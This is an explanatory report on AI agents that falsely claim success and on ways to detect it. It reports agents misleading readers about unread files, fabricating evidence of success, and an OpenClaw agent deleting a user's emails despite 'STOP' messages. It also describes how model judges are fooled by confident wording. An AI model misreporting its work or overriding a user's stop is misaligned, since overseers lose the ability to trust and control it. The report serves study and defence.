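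A summary can also give precise numbers and still leave out the decisive detail. In a release check, GPT-5.6-terra reported that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules". This was true, but the agent never opened 85 of them. Compiling a file confirms that the computer can process it, but doesn't show the model its contents.

### How often agents left the gap out

Agents left at least one file untouched in 774 of the 1,140 runs (67.9 percent) and misled the reader about it in 622 of those (80.4 percent).

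| Result | Runs | Share of incomplete runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Touched every file | 366 | – | 32.4% |
| Admitted the gap | 152 | 19.6% | 76.8% |
| Left the gap out | 213 | 27.5% | 42.0% |
| Falsely claimed a full review | 409 | 52.8% | 58.2% |

The models misled readers in different ways. Claude Opus 5 left 61 reviews incomplete and falsely claimed a full review in 36 of them (59.0 percent), but it never misled by omission. Grok-4.6 left 82 incomplete and falsely claimed a full review in only 8 (9.8 percent), but it failed to mention the gap in another 54. On a test that counted only false claims, Grok-4.6 would therefore look far more honest. If omissions also count, Grok-4.6 misled the reader in 75.6 percent of its incomplete reviews, compared with 59.0 percent for Opus 5.

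Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2 percent of the planted defects, about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had touched every file. In one release check, Opus 5 reported that it had read all 221 modules and that this was "not a sample". It had never opened 46 of them, and one of those contained the only defect it missed.

Agents that admitted a gap missed even more defects, at 76.8 percent. Many of these admissions came from the proof task, where defects were especially hard to find, so the higher rate doesn't show that candid agents are worse reviewers. A reader who is told about a gap can also get someone to finish the review. The mix of tasks may affect the other miss rates as well, so the factor of 1.8 doesn't isolate the effect of a false claim. Most of the harm comes from not reading. Agents reported a defect 83.2 percent of the time when all the lines needed to recognise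 it had reached the model, compared with 1.8 percent otherwise.

### How far these figures apply

Smyth and colleagues used only five tasks, which they built to test thoroughness by spreading evidence across many files. They chose this design partly because simpler sets of files didn't reliably produce the behavior. They refined the tasks mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, which may have made that model's results worse. An agent that changes one setting and reports on it will probably leave out less.

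A human reviewer might also reasonably skip some of the 519 planning documents. But the prompts asked the agents to report how they had scoped the review, so an agent that skipped some only had to say so.

Using a model as the judge is a smaller concern here because it did not determine which files counted as touched. When the researchers had it label each incomplete run eight times, all eight labels agreed in 91.1 percent of cases. Most disagreements were over whether the agent had claimed a full review or only failed to mention the gap, and both count as misleading. But consistent labels can still be wrong, and the judge comes from the same company as three of the models it judged.

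The lenient test overstates how thorough the agents were. In 17.8 percent of the runs that touched every file, the agent read less than half of the lines.

### Reviews shared among subagents

An obvious remedy for a long review is to split it among subagents, which each do part of the work and report back to the main agent. Smyth and colleagues tested this in 1,200 more runs of the same five tasks, using three Claude models and three GPT-5.6 models. They told the agents to use subagents in half of the runs and forbade it in the other half.

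| Measure | Subagents forbidden | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Files touched, on average | 86.9% | 97.3% |
| Lines read, on average | 67.0% | 87.3% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Incomplete reviews | 342 of 600 | 195 of 600 |
| – falsely claimed a full review | 207 | 98 |
| – left the gap out | 69 | 85 |
| – admitted the gap | 66 | 12 |

Subagents clearly improved the reviews. They also lowered the share of all runs that misled the reader, from 46.0 to 30.5 percent, because more reviews were complete. But among incomplete reviews, the misleading share rose from 80.7 to 93.8 percent. In this group, false claims of a full review fell from 60.5 to 50.3 percent, but more summaries left out that the review was incomplete, and almost none disclosed it.

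These results aren't evidence that delegation makes an agent less honest. With delegation, the number of incomplete reviews fell by 147, and the 195 that remained may differ from those. An agent that knows it has skipped a folder can send a subagent to read it, which would complete a review that the agent would otherwise have honestly reported as partial. The remaining gaps would mostly be ones that the main agent never noticed, and it may have repeated a subagent's "all files reviewed" without knowing that it was false. The experiment didn't test this explanation. Either way, a report based on subagents' work is more likely to be complete but hardly ever includes a warning when it isn't.

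Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 warns that the model can relay subagents' claims unchecked, but gives little evidence for this. The warning comes from Claude Mythos 5, another Anthropic model, which the company asked to compare a draft of the card with internal discussions. Mythos 5 pointed out that the draft didn't cover how Opus 5 behaves when directing other agents, although internal reports and preliminary measurements suggested this problem. Anthropic called the review "broadly reasonable" and plans to include such settings in future assessments, but the card doesn't report how often the problem occurs.

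Some agents in OverclaimBench did check what their subagents told them. In one infrastructure review, Claude Fable 5 had a subagent read several groups of files and confirmed the subagent's main findings before including them in its report. The report listed which files the main agent had read and which it had delegated, and it identified the disabled fraud alarm.

### When the agent relies on its own summary

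An agent's own summaries can also mislead it. Compaction replaces a long session with a shorter summary, which the model usually writes itself. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) explains that the model no longer receives whatever the summary leaves out. If the user's rule "don't delete anything yet" appeared only in the conversation and the summary omits it, the agent continues the task without that rule.

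Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, described what may be such a case in posts on 23 February 2026 (reproduced in Willison, 2026). She had asked an OpenClaw agent to check her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". The agent began deleting emails anyway. Over the next few minutes, she sent it messages including "Do not do that" and "STOP OPENCLAW", but it kept going until she ran to the computer and stopped it.

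Yue said her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, which lost the instruction. The same procedure had worked for weeks on a test inbox, according to Fortune (2026). That small inbox may never have triggered compaction, so weeks of success there would be little evidence that the procedure would work on the real one.

Her explanation is plausible but unconfirmed. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes a follow-up in which she said she had earlier deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find, might have missed one, and hadn't figured that part out. A lost instruction also doesn't explain why the agent ignored new messages telling it to stop. Perhaps the harness didn't pass them on while the agent was working. It's also unclear how much she lost. Fortune reports that she lost the entire inbox, but the screenshot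 shows commands aimed at older emails that weren't on a list to keep.

A controlled experiment supports her explanation. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave an agent running on the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b a similar inbox and the rule "don't act until I tell you to". In each of 100 runs, they waited until after compaction, then sent a scripted message such as "continue", which didn't authorise any deletion.

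- Before compaction, the agent deleted nothing in any session.
- After compaction, it deleted emails in 30 sessions. The summary had dropped the rule in 28 of them.
- When the researchers repeated the rule in the first message after compaction, it still deleted emails in 13 sessions.

Only 25 of the 100 summaries kept the rule. The agent deleted emails in 2 of those 25 sessions (8 percent) and in 28 of the other 75 (37 percent). Repeating the rule may have failed in some sessions because the summary had also changed the task. In the example printed in the paper, the summary had changed the request from suggesting deletions to deleting promotional emails and spam.

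### Which instructions compaction loses

Summaries drop some kinds of instruction much more often than others. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, extracted 269 instructions that users had given before a compaction in 44 real coding sessions from SWE-chat. The next summary dropped 19 percent of them overall, but the rate was 6.2 percent for instructions about what to build, 35.9 percent for those about how to work, and 36.8 percent for those about what to leave alone.

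The researchers suggest that a model writing a summary keeps what it needs to continue the task. It can't continue without the requirement that the page have a refund button, but it can continue without the rule against touching the customer database. If the summary omits the button, the agent might still find it in the half-finished code, whereas a rule about what not to do often exists only in the conversation.

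Repeated compaction makes the loss worse. In another experiment, agents had to rebuild a program under three rules against cheating: no copying the original, no wrapping it in new code, and no internet access. On average, the first summary omitted about one of the three rules and the tenth omitted about two, even though the harness's instructions were to keep the user's constraints. The agent writes each new summary from the last one, so a dropped rule is unlikely to return. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted an average of 0.51 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 omitted 1.76, and GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73.

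More frequent compaction made no measurable difference to the benchmark scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, so the loss didn't show up there. Salle and colleagues also found no evidence that losing the rules led to cheating, which began before the first compaction. In the real sessions, they measured only whether an instruction survived, not whether the agent later broke it.

Wang and colleagues found much larger losses. The compaction methods they tested kept an average of 17 percent of the rules they had inserted into long conversations. Most of the models were small or open-weight, and many of the conversations were separate chats joined together, so a rule from the beginning could look irrelevant by the end. But even with 126 rules that had been part of real coding tasks from the start, no method kept more than 28.6 percent. The 19 percent loss in real sessions is probably a better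 guide for someone using a leading coding agent, though that is still a high rate when the lost instruction protects an inbox.

Anthropic reports that its newer model Mythos 5.1 is less likely than earlier models to ignore explicit constraints, but this helps only when the constraints are still in the model's input. *Governance Decay* (2026) similarly distinguishes rules that compaction deletes from rules that remain but lose their influence as a conversation grows. Repeating a rule may help it keep its influence, but preventing its deletion requires storing it where compaction can't remove it.

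Wang and colleagues tested a fairly simple way to do this. A small model reads each user message and copies any lasting rule into a separate list, which the harness adds to every summary. The list kept between 90.3 and 95.1 percent of the rules. When a model answered two-choice questions about what to do next, the list raised the share of answers that followed the rules from about 54 percent, little better than guessing, to at least 93.4 percent.

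A list isn't enough for an action as hard to undo as deleting an inbox, because the agent sometimes deleted emails even when it had the rule. It is safer to give the agent a login that can read and label emails but not delete them.

### Finding out what the agent did not examine

The simplest check on a review is to require the agent to list what it didn't examine. OverclaimBench shows that "Describe the scope of your review" is too vague. A better request is "List every file in the billing folder that you did not open, and every file that you only searched". The agent could then leave out the refund files only by giving an incomplete list, which the developer can check.

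The agent may get that list wrong too, so the harness should compute coverage from the trajectory. Following the method in OverclaimBench, it would:

1. Save a list of the files in scope before the review starts.
2. Find the lines in each file that appear in none of the others.
3. Search the tool results for those lines, including the results that subagents received.
4. Print the files without a match and, for the rest, the share of those lines that reached the model.

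For the billing review, this method would show that the agent touched 8 of the 12 files and name the four refund files it missed. The share of lines matters because a single search could touch all 12 files. The harness can add the result to the end of the report, so the developer gets it even if the agent doesn't mention the gap. The method doesn't work on pages the agent views only as screenshots, or on files with no unique lines.

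An agent that has read everything may still have missed something in it. When Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single faulty proof to sign off, it sometimes restated the incorrect step correctly, without mentioning the change, and approved the proof. Asking the agent to quote the exact line that supports each important conclusion would make such errors easier to catch, because the developer can compare the quotation with the file.

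Coverage also doesn't show which gaps matter. If an agent skips 40 of 221 files, most of them may be harmless lists of names. The developer can therefore ask, "Which finding, or which thing you didn't check, is most likely to change my decision to release?" None of these studies tested such a question. An agent can't name a gap it doesn't know about, so the developer should first give it the computed list of unread files. The agent can then open the four refund files and answer from their contents.

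## Detecting false success with state checks, classifiers and model judges

A company whose agents finish 1,000 tasks a day can't check the claims in every report by hand, so it needs programs or other models to find the runs that only appear to have succeeded. Checks of the end state are the most reliable, but someone has to write them, and they need access to the system. Detectors that only read text are easier to set up, but they are also easier to fool.

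### Writing the postcondition before the run

The developer should write the postcondition before the agent starts. A developer who has already read the agent's report that it "pushed the fix" will tend to check whether the agent pushed something, which is a weaker condition than the fix being in the product.

The check should also use a route that the agent did not. If the agent pushed to the wrong repository, the git settings in its folder will lead back to the same repository and seem to confirm the push. Downloading the release branch from the company's server exposes the mistake. For the invoicing task, the developer might write:

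| Claim | Evidence | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| The due date is right | A test invoice created in the released product, dated 1 March with 14 days to pay | Any due date other than 15 March |
| The tests pass | A new run of the billing tests on a clean copy of the release branch | A failure, or fewer than 40 tests |
| The fix is in the product | The due-date function in a new download of the release branch | The old version of the function |
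| The notice is public | The company's page in a browser with no login | No notice on that page |

A check tests the agent's claim of success only if the developer can name a result that would refute it. Records the agent can alter, such as a log or a test script in its own folder, are not independent evidence.

Some checks need a third result besides true and false. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) gives each tool action a verifier that can also return "unknown", because a system may take time to display a change. If the notice isn't on the company's page after five seconds, the check should return "unknown".

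A check can also change what it examines. For example, the test invoice in the table adds a record to the billing system, so the developer should create it for a test customer and delete it afterward. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) recommends running such checks on a copy where possible, then examining the final files and services again.

Agents often don't even read back what they wrote. *Soteria* (2026) tested Gemini 3 Flash with and without a system that enforces rules on agents' tool calls. In one task without enforcement, the agent listed some machine-learning experiments and wrote a file naming the best one, but didn't look at the folder before writing or read the file afterward. The agent broke at least one rule in 21 of 43 tasks without enforcement and in none with it. These figures count broken rules, not wrong files, and an agent can read back a wrong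 file and accept it.

A harness can also keep the agent from finishing until a check passes. Agentic Software Engineering's *Verify* describes a "stop hook", a script that runs the tests when the agent tries to end a step and blocks the attempt if they fail. The developer should keep the tests where the agent can't edit them and limit the number of attempts, since an agent with an impossible task could otherwise continue indefinitely.

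### Checks before each write

A check after the run can reveal that the agent sent a refund it shouldn't have, but the money is already gone. Some harnesses therefore check each write (any action that changes stored data) before carrying it out. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) tested such checks in *Reason Less, Verify More*, using the airline tasks of tau2-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves a simulated customer and a program compares the final database with the correct one.

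The airline's tools accepted requests that its rules prohibited. If the agent asked to cancel a ticket that the customer had no right to cancel, the tool cancelled it and returned a normal result. In 78 percent of failures with the small model GPT-4o mini, the database ended up wrong but no tool returned an error.

The researchers added what they call gates, which are short programs that contain no model:

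1. The agent requests a write, such as cancelling a reservation.
2. The gate reads the reservation from the database and applies the airline's rules on fares, timing, insurance and flights already taken.
3. If the rules allow the cancellation, the harness carries it out. Otherwise, it leaves the database unchanged and tells the agent why.

Four gates raised the success rate from 29.6 to 42.0 percent, with 250 runs per condition. A repeat with 750 runs per condition gave almost the same gain, from 30.8 to 43.1 percent. The agent also became more consistent, completing 26 percent of tasks on all five attempts, up from 8 percent.

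The gates varied widely in accuracy. When the researchers compared blocked writes with the correct solutions, the cancellation gate had been right to block all 161 of its writes, but the baggage gate had been right about only 2 of 42. A gate like that blocks legitimate work, so developers should review a sample of blocked actions before relying on a new gate.

The cancellation gate was especially useful in a task where the customer lied to obtain a cancellation. The agents handled this task correctly in all 16 attempts with gates, but in at most one of 16 without them. The gate read the reservation from the database, so the customer's false information didn't affect its decision.

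However, a gate works only if a program can check the rule against stored data, and the agent may still not find the correct action after a gate blocks a wrong one. In one task, a gate repeatedly blocked the agent, which failed all five attempts. Gates didn't improve results on retail tasks, where the tools already refused forbidden requests. Reddy and colleagues tested the gates on the same tasks throughout, so the gain on new tasks may be smaller. A trial with GPT-5.2 also showed an improvement, from 61.2 to 71.6 percent, but nobody has repeated it.

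*How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) used the same airline tasks to test a gate that blocks writes that break its rules. Without the gate, an agent running on Qwen3-235B made at least one wrong write in 54 of 100 conversations. The rules would have blocked none of the 49 writes in the correct solutions, which suggests that they were not too strict but doesn't show that they would catch every wrong write.

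Similar checks exist for shell commands and screen actions. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) describes a check that runs before a shell command and confirms that the program exists, the command line is valid and the program has the requested options. It would stop a misspelled option but allow a valid command that deletes the wrong folder.

*Neuro-Symbolic Computer Use* (2026) describes checking the state of the computer before every action that could change it. These checks can also reveal that the previous action failed. If a click on "Save" did nothing, the next check finds the record unsaved when, according to the agent's plan, it should be saved. No check follows the last action, which in the invoicing example is posting the notice, so the harness still needs one at the end of the run.

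### How often agents falsely claim success

Gates and postconditions require someone to know in advance what to check. For other tasks, companies often use a model judge, a language model that reads the record of a run and decides whether the agent succeeded. Advani tested how well such judges detect false success on two benchmarks where programs had already checked the end state.

The larger set contains 9,876 tau2-bench runs by agents from eight model families, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. The agents failed in 1,730 runs. Advani sorted these failures by the wording of the closing message. He labeled a failure as false success if the message used phrases such as "has been cancelled", and as honest failure if it used phrases such as "I'm unable to". He labeled messages with both or neither as ambiguous. He then checked 200 of the labels by hand and agreed with 91.5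 percent.

False success made up 45 to 48 percent of failures in the airline and retail tasks, but only 3 percent in telecom. In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer could check the state independently and so might have noticed a false claim. If that explains the difference, giving someone other than the agent a way to check the state would greatly reduce false success.

The 3 percent doesn't prove this, because telecom was the only domain of its kind and produced just 15 false successes. Agents also failed less often in telecom, in about 11 percent of runs compared with 22 percent in the other domains, and fixing a customer's phone is a different job from issuing a refund. Some of Advani's phrases concern refunds, so they may have been less suited to telecom. A proper test would use the same tasks with and without the customer's ability to check.

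The second set comes from AppWorld, where agents write code to operate simulated apps for email, payments and shopping. Some of these agents finish by recording "success" or "fail" in a database, so Advani didn't have to interpret their wording. Agents recorded success in 75.8 percent of the 1,879 failed runs that had such a status.

The 75.8 percent figure covers only two agent designs, because the others recorded success whenever they finished. It also leaves out 3,120 runs in which the agent stopped without recording a status. The runs used old models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, so the figure is a poor guide to current agents.

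These percentages are shares of failures, not of all runs. In tau2-bench, the 616 false successes make up about 6 percent of all runs. The share of failures that were false successes also varied widely by model. It was 13 percent for GPT-5.2 and 79 percent for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Qwen3-Max-Thinking often reasoned that an action should have worked but didn't check whether it had.

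### What misled the judges

Advani compared detectors by AUROC. For a detector that scores each run by how likely it is to be a false success, AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen bad run gets a higher score than a randomly chosen good one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, guessing gives 0.5, and a result below 0.5 means the detector tends to rank the runs backward.

| | tau2-bench | AppWorld |
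|---|---|---|
| Best model judge | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| Text classifier | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| What the detector had to tell apart from false success | Real success | Honest failure |

For tau2-bench, Advani tried five judge models with five prompts, and none exceeded 0.65. One prompt gave the judge a list of criteria to check, and another removed everything the agent had written. Giving the judge the full task specification, which the agent itself hadn't received, didn't help either.

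The judges put too much weight on confident language. Three of them rated how complete each run was on a scale from 0 to 1. Their ratings were 0.27 to 0.36 points higher when the agent used words such as "successfully" than when it admitted a problem, whether or not the agent had completed the task.

The AppWorld runs had no closing messages, but the judges seemed to treat a long series of actions as evidence of finished work, even if the agent had only read data. Advani then added to the prompt that reading alone can't complete a task that requires a change. This raised GPT-4o's AUROC from 0.39 to 0.54 but lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 0.37 to 0.27.

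All five judge models date from 2024 or 2025, so current models may do better. But even a better model can't reliably detect a false success when the transcript doesn't show whether the refund reached the database.

The text classifiers were far simpler. One counts the words and pairs of words in each run, gives more weight to the rarer ones, and learns from labeled examples which tend to appear in false successes. It takes about a thousandth of a second per run, compared with about four seconds for a judge. A neural network with 184 million parameters did no better than this classifier.

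These classifiers don't check the outcome either. They learn what false successes look like in one setting, so they work poorly in others. When Advani trained them on airline tasks and tested them on retail tasks, or the reverse, AUROC fell to between 0.66 and 0.70. Adding 50 to 100 labeled examples of each kind from the new setting raised it to between 0.79 and 0.83. To label those examples, a company would first have to check the end states of the runs.

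The 0.95 for AppWorld doesn't show that the classifier can tell false successes from real ones, which is what a company needs in practice. In AppWorld, Advani tested only whether it could distinguish agents that wrongly recorded success from agents that recorded a failure, and the status field already shows that difference.

### What happens to 1,000 runs

AUROC doesn't show how many alarms will be false, because that depends on how common false successes are. In Advani's tau2-bench test data, which left out honest and ambiguous failures, about 7 percent of runs were false successes. If the classifier flags the most suspicious tenth of 1,000 such runs, the result is roughly this:

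| | False successes | Real successes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 880 | 900 |
| Total | 70 | 930 | 1,000 |

A reviewer who opens the 100 flagged runs finds 50 of the 70 false successes, compared with about 7 in 100 runs chosen at random. But half of the alarms are false, and the other 20 false successes are in runs that weren't flagged. The classifier is useful for deciding what to review first, but a run that it doesn't flag is still unverified.

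The ratio of correct detections to false alarms gets worse when false successes are rarer. If only 10 in 1,000 runs were false successes and the classifier's error rates stayed the same, it would catch about 7 and raise about 53 false alarms.

The classifier would probably also do worse on new tasks. Its published results at different flag rates imply an AUROC of roughly 0.91, compared with the 0.83 it reached on new tasks. The flag-rate results probably come from a test in which the training and test runs included the same tasks.

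Advani also reports that the best judge caught only 13 percent of false successes when flagging a tenth of the runs, compared with 72 percent for the classifier. This comparison is unfair to the judge. The judge's results imply that about 45 percent of its test runs were false successes, so even a perfect judge could have caught only about 22 percent of them by flagging a tenth of the runs. The AUROC comparison doesn't have this problem, because AUROC doesn't depend on how common false successes are.

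### Comparing each claim with the records

A model can do much better when it has a narrower question. Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector, which uses GPT-6 Astra to check an agent's report against the preceding trajectory. Guided by the researchers' categories of unfaithful claims, it splits the report into claims and looks for records that support or contradict them. For each claim, it returns a verdict with the evidence and a reason.

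They compared it with a baseline in which the same model received the same material and the prompt "Can you find any unfaithful claims in the report?" Both methods checked 2,356 claims from 409 reports that people had already labeled.

| Measure | FaithDetector | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Precision: flagged claims that were unfaithful | 90.93% | 78.75% |
| Recall: unfaithful claims that it flagged | 86.98% | 59.71% |
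| Macro-F1 | 93.06% | 80.42% |

The F1 score combines precision and recall and is low if either is low. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for unfaithful and faithful claims. These percentages imply that the reports contained about 480 unfaithful claims. FaithDetector missed about 60 of them and raised about 40 false alarms, while the baseline missed about 195 and raised about 80.

In one report, the agent claimed to have built a list with "infinite scroll", which loads more entries as the user moves down the page. The code had a "Load more" button instead. FaithDetector flagged the difference, but the baseline didn't. FaithDetector also raised a false alarm because the agent hadn't confirmed that a file normally created by an installation command existed. The command had succeeded, and the annotators considered that sufficient evidence.

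FaithDetector's results are compatible with Advani's because the two studies tested different things. Advani's judges had to decide whether a task had succeeded, often without the information they needed, while FaithDetector only has to decide whether the records it is given support a claim. It also uses a much newer model. The simple baseline scored 80.42 percent, which suggests that much of the good performance comes from the newer model and the easier judgment.

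Splitting the report into claims probably helps too, since one confident sentence can't then determine the whole verdict. But Yang and colleagues changed several things at once, so their comparison doesn't show whether the categories, the splitting or the required evidence produced the improvement. They also warn that their labels may share some of the detector's errors.

FaithDetector can only be as accurate as the trajectory. If a tool returned "Created file" without creating one, the trajectory supports the agent's claim that the file exists. Detecting this failure still requires looking for the file.

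*LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes a tool that leaves the verdict to a human reviewer. The tool records an agent's messages, commands and results. A model then groups these records into steps and links each claim to the files, actions and tests behind it. The reviewer can start from a claim such as "the tests pass" and follow the links to the test run.

In one example, an agent added a route-finding function to NetworkX, a Python library for analyzing networks. The first version passed the tests, but the agent then noticed that it didn't handle missing points properly and added a fix and another test. The final report included only one passing test run, but LEDGER linked each test to the part of the function it covered.

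Kim and colleagues present only two examples and didn't measure whether LEDGER helps reviewers find more errors or work faster. Its model can also link a claim to the wrong test, so the tool keeps the original records available for comparison. LEDGER should save reviewers some searching, but they still have to open the test.

### Catching a failure before the run ends

Zhao and colleagues tested whether a model could recognize a failing run while it was still in progress. They took 600 command-line runs, half of which eventually failed, and cut them off at different points to produce 2,659 partial records. Claude Sonnet 4.6 read each record without knowing how the run ended and had to decide whether the agent had already passed the point after which it never recovered.

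The monitor's alarms were correct 82 percent of the time, but it missed most of the failed runs. It caught 18.2 percent of them when it was given only the task's name, and 28.8 percent when it was also given the main requirements. It flagged only 3.7 to 8.7 percent of failed runs before the agent could no longer recover.

The requirements helped most with failures that produce no visible error. When the agent ignored an instruction, the monitor caught 3 percent of cases without the requirements and 22 percent with them. Problems with the environment, such as a missing program, usually produce visible errors, so detection rose only from 38 to 42 percent. Such a monitor should therefore have the postconditions as well as the task's name.

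Even a late alarm could save time, because 82 percent of the failed runs continued without progress after the point of no recovery. It might also prevent some false reports, because agents fabricated evidence of success in 26 percent of failed runs, and 84 percent of those fabrications began at or after that point. Nobody has tested whether stopping the agent then would give the user a more accurate account.

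### Verifiers that inspect the computer

The newest verifiers for computer-use agents gather evidence of their own. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *VeriCUA*, describe one that starts work after the agent has finished:

1. It explores the computer to learn which applications, folders and databases are relevant.
2. It turns the user's instruction into a list of requirements and marks which ones are mandatory.
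3. It chooses checks for each requirement, such as reading a file, querying a database or taking a new screenshot.
4. Fixed rules convert the findings into a verdict of success or failure, or into no verdict if the evidence is insufficient.

The verifier can use the agent's claim that it finished to decide where to look, but not as evidence that a requirement was met. It can confirm a requirement with one direct reading of stored data, but needs two separate findings to reject one. It may also read the file, since a screen can display text that the application hasn't saved.

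The researchers compared VeriCUA with a model judge and with a model-written script for checking each task. The first three numeric columns show how many failed runs each method wrongly accepted.

| Test environment | Model judge | Written script | VeriCUA | Runs on which VeriCUA gave a verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld (phone apps) | 15.4% | 16.9% | 7.7% | 82% |
| OSWorld (desktop work) | 27.9% | 25.9% | 13.9% | 78% |
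| ScienceBoard (scientific software) | 24.8% | 21.7% | 5.4% | 70% |

When the agent had falsely reported completion, VeriCUA rejected the report about 80 percent of the time. All the methods used the same model, Gemini 3 Flash, so the advantage comes from how VeriCUA gathers and weighs evidence. Part of that advantage comes from cases where VeriCUA gave no verdict, which the researchers counted as rejections. This also makes it reject more real successes. On OSWorld, it accepted 71.3 percent of them, compared with 78.1 percent for the written scripts.

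VeriCUA also had unusual access on the simulated phone, where it could read every data store that the benchmark's own checking program could read. A company can give a judge this access on its own computers but not inside a social network's database. When VeriCUA had only recordings of a set of difficult runs, its accuracy was 70.4 percent, compared with 57.4 to 65.7 percent for three other judges. It also makes roughly ten times as many model calls as a judge that reads a run once.

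A verifier with this much access must not change anything. VeriCUA can run only a fixed list of read-only commands, and it compares the files it examines before and after its check. The verifier in *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) relies mainly on instructions and a second model's judgment to prevent changes. The paper recommends running such verifiers in an isolated environment with limited permissions, which is much safer than relying on instructions.

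A verifier can reject most wrong results and still leave many among those it accepts. In *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026), a verifier that ran at the end of each of 229 retail tasks rejected 83 of the 137 wrong results and 16 of the 92 correct ones. The share of all tasks that ended with an accepted false claim of completion fell from 57.21 to 20.96 percent. But 54 of the 130 results the verifier accepted were still wrong, because the agent had failed on most of the tasks.

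The labels used to score verifiers also contain errors, so a verifier can lose points for correctly rejecting a failed run. For *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), an expert rechecked 30 apparently successful runs from a human-labeled benchmark and found that 8 had been wrongly labeled as successes. In one, the agent was asked to find a picture of a desktop screenshot but chose a mobile one.

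A correct end state also doesn't show whether the agent should have consulted the user. *Fara-1.5* (2026), which presents a model for computer use, therefore checks separately for steps that need the user's approval. It rejects training runs in which the agent took such a step without approval, even if the result was right.

### Choosing between the methods

| Method | Catches | Misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
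| Postcondition check | Any failure that the condition describes | Requirements that nobody wrote down | Someone's time for each type of task, and access to the system |
| Gate before a write | Writes that break a known rule | Permitted writes that the user didn't want | Writing and auditing each rule, with no model calls |
| Text classifier | Runs that resemble earlier false successes | Unfamiliar wording and tasks | Labeled runs from each setting, then about a millisecond per run |
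| Judge reading the transcript | Failures that the agent admits or that are obvious | Confident false claims | One model call, or about four seconds |
| FaithDetector | Claims that the records contradict or don't support | Omissions, and false signals in the records | A strong model reading the whole trajectory |
| LEDGER | Nothing by itself, but shows the evidence behind a claim | Wrong or missing links | Model calls and a reviewer's time |
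| Monitor of unfinished runs | Some failures, usually once they are beyond recovery | More than 70 percent of lost runs | Repeated model calls during the run |
| VeriCUA | Most false reports of completion | State that it can't read | About ten times the calls of a single judge |

For a task that agents repeat every day, such as posting notices or changing invoices, it makes sense to write the postconditions once and check them after every run, because each run then needs very little extra work. Gates are worth adding for irreversible actions, particularly if the tool itself accepts anything.

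One-off tasks seldom justify a custom check. For these, the company can use a classifier to choose which runs to examine first, then use a claim checker or a verifier like VeriCUA on the most important ones. Payments and releases to customers warrant a direct check of the end state, even if no tool has flagged the run.

The company should also check the end states of a random sample of unflagged runs. Otherwise it can't learn how many failures its detectors miss. Based on the figures from Advani's classifier, 100 unflagged runs would contain about two false successes, so a small sample could easily contain none. Checking several hundred over a few months would give a usable estimate, and any false successes found would provide new labeled examples for the classifier.
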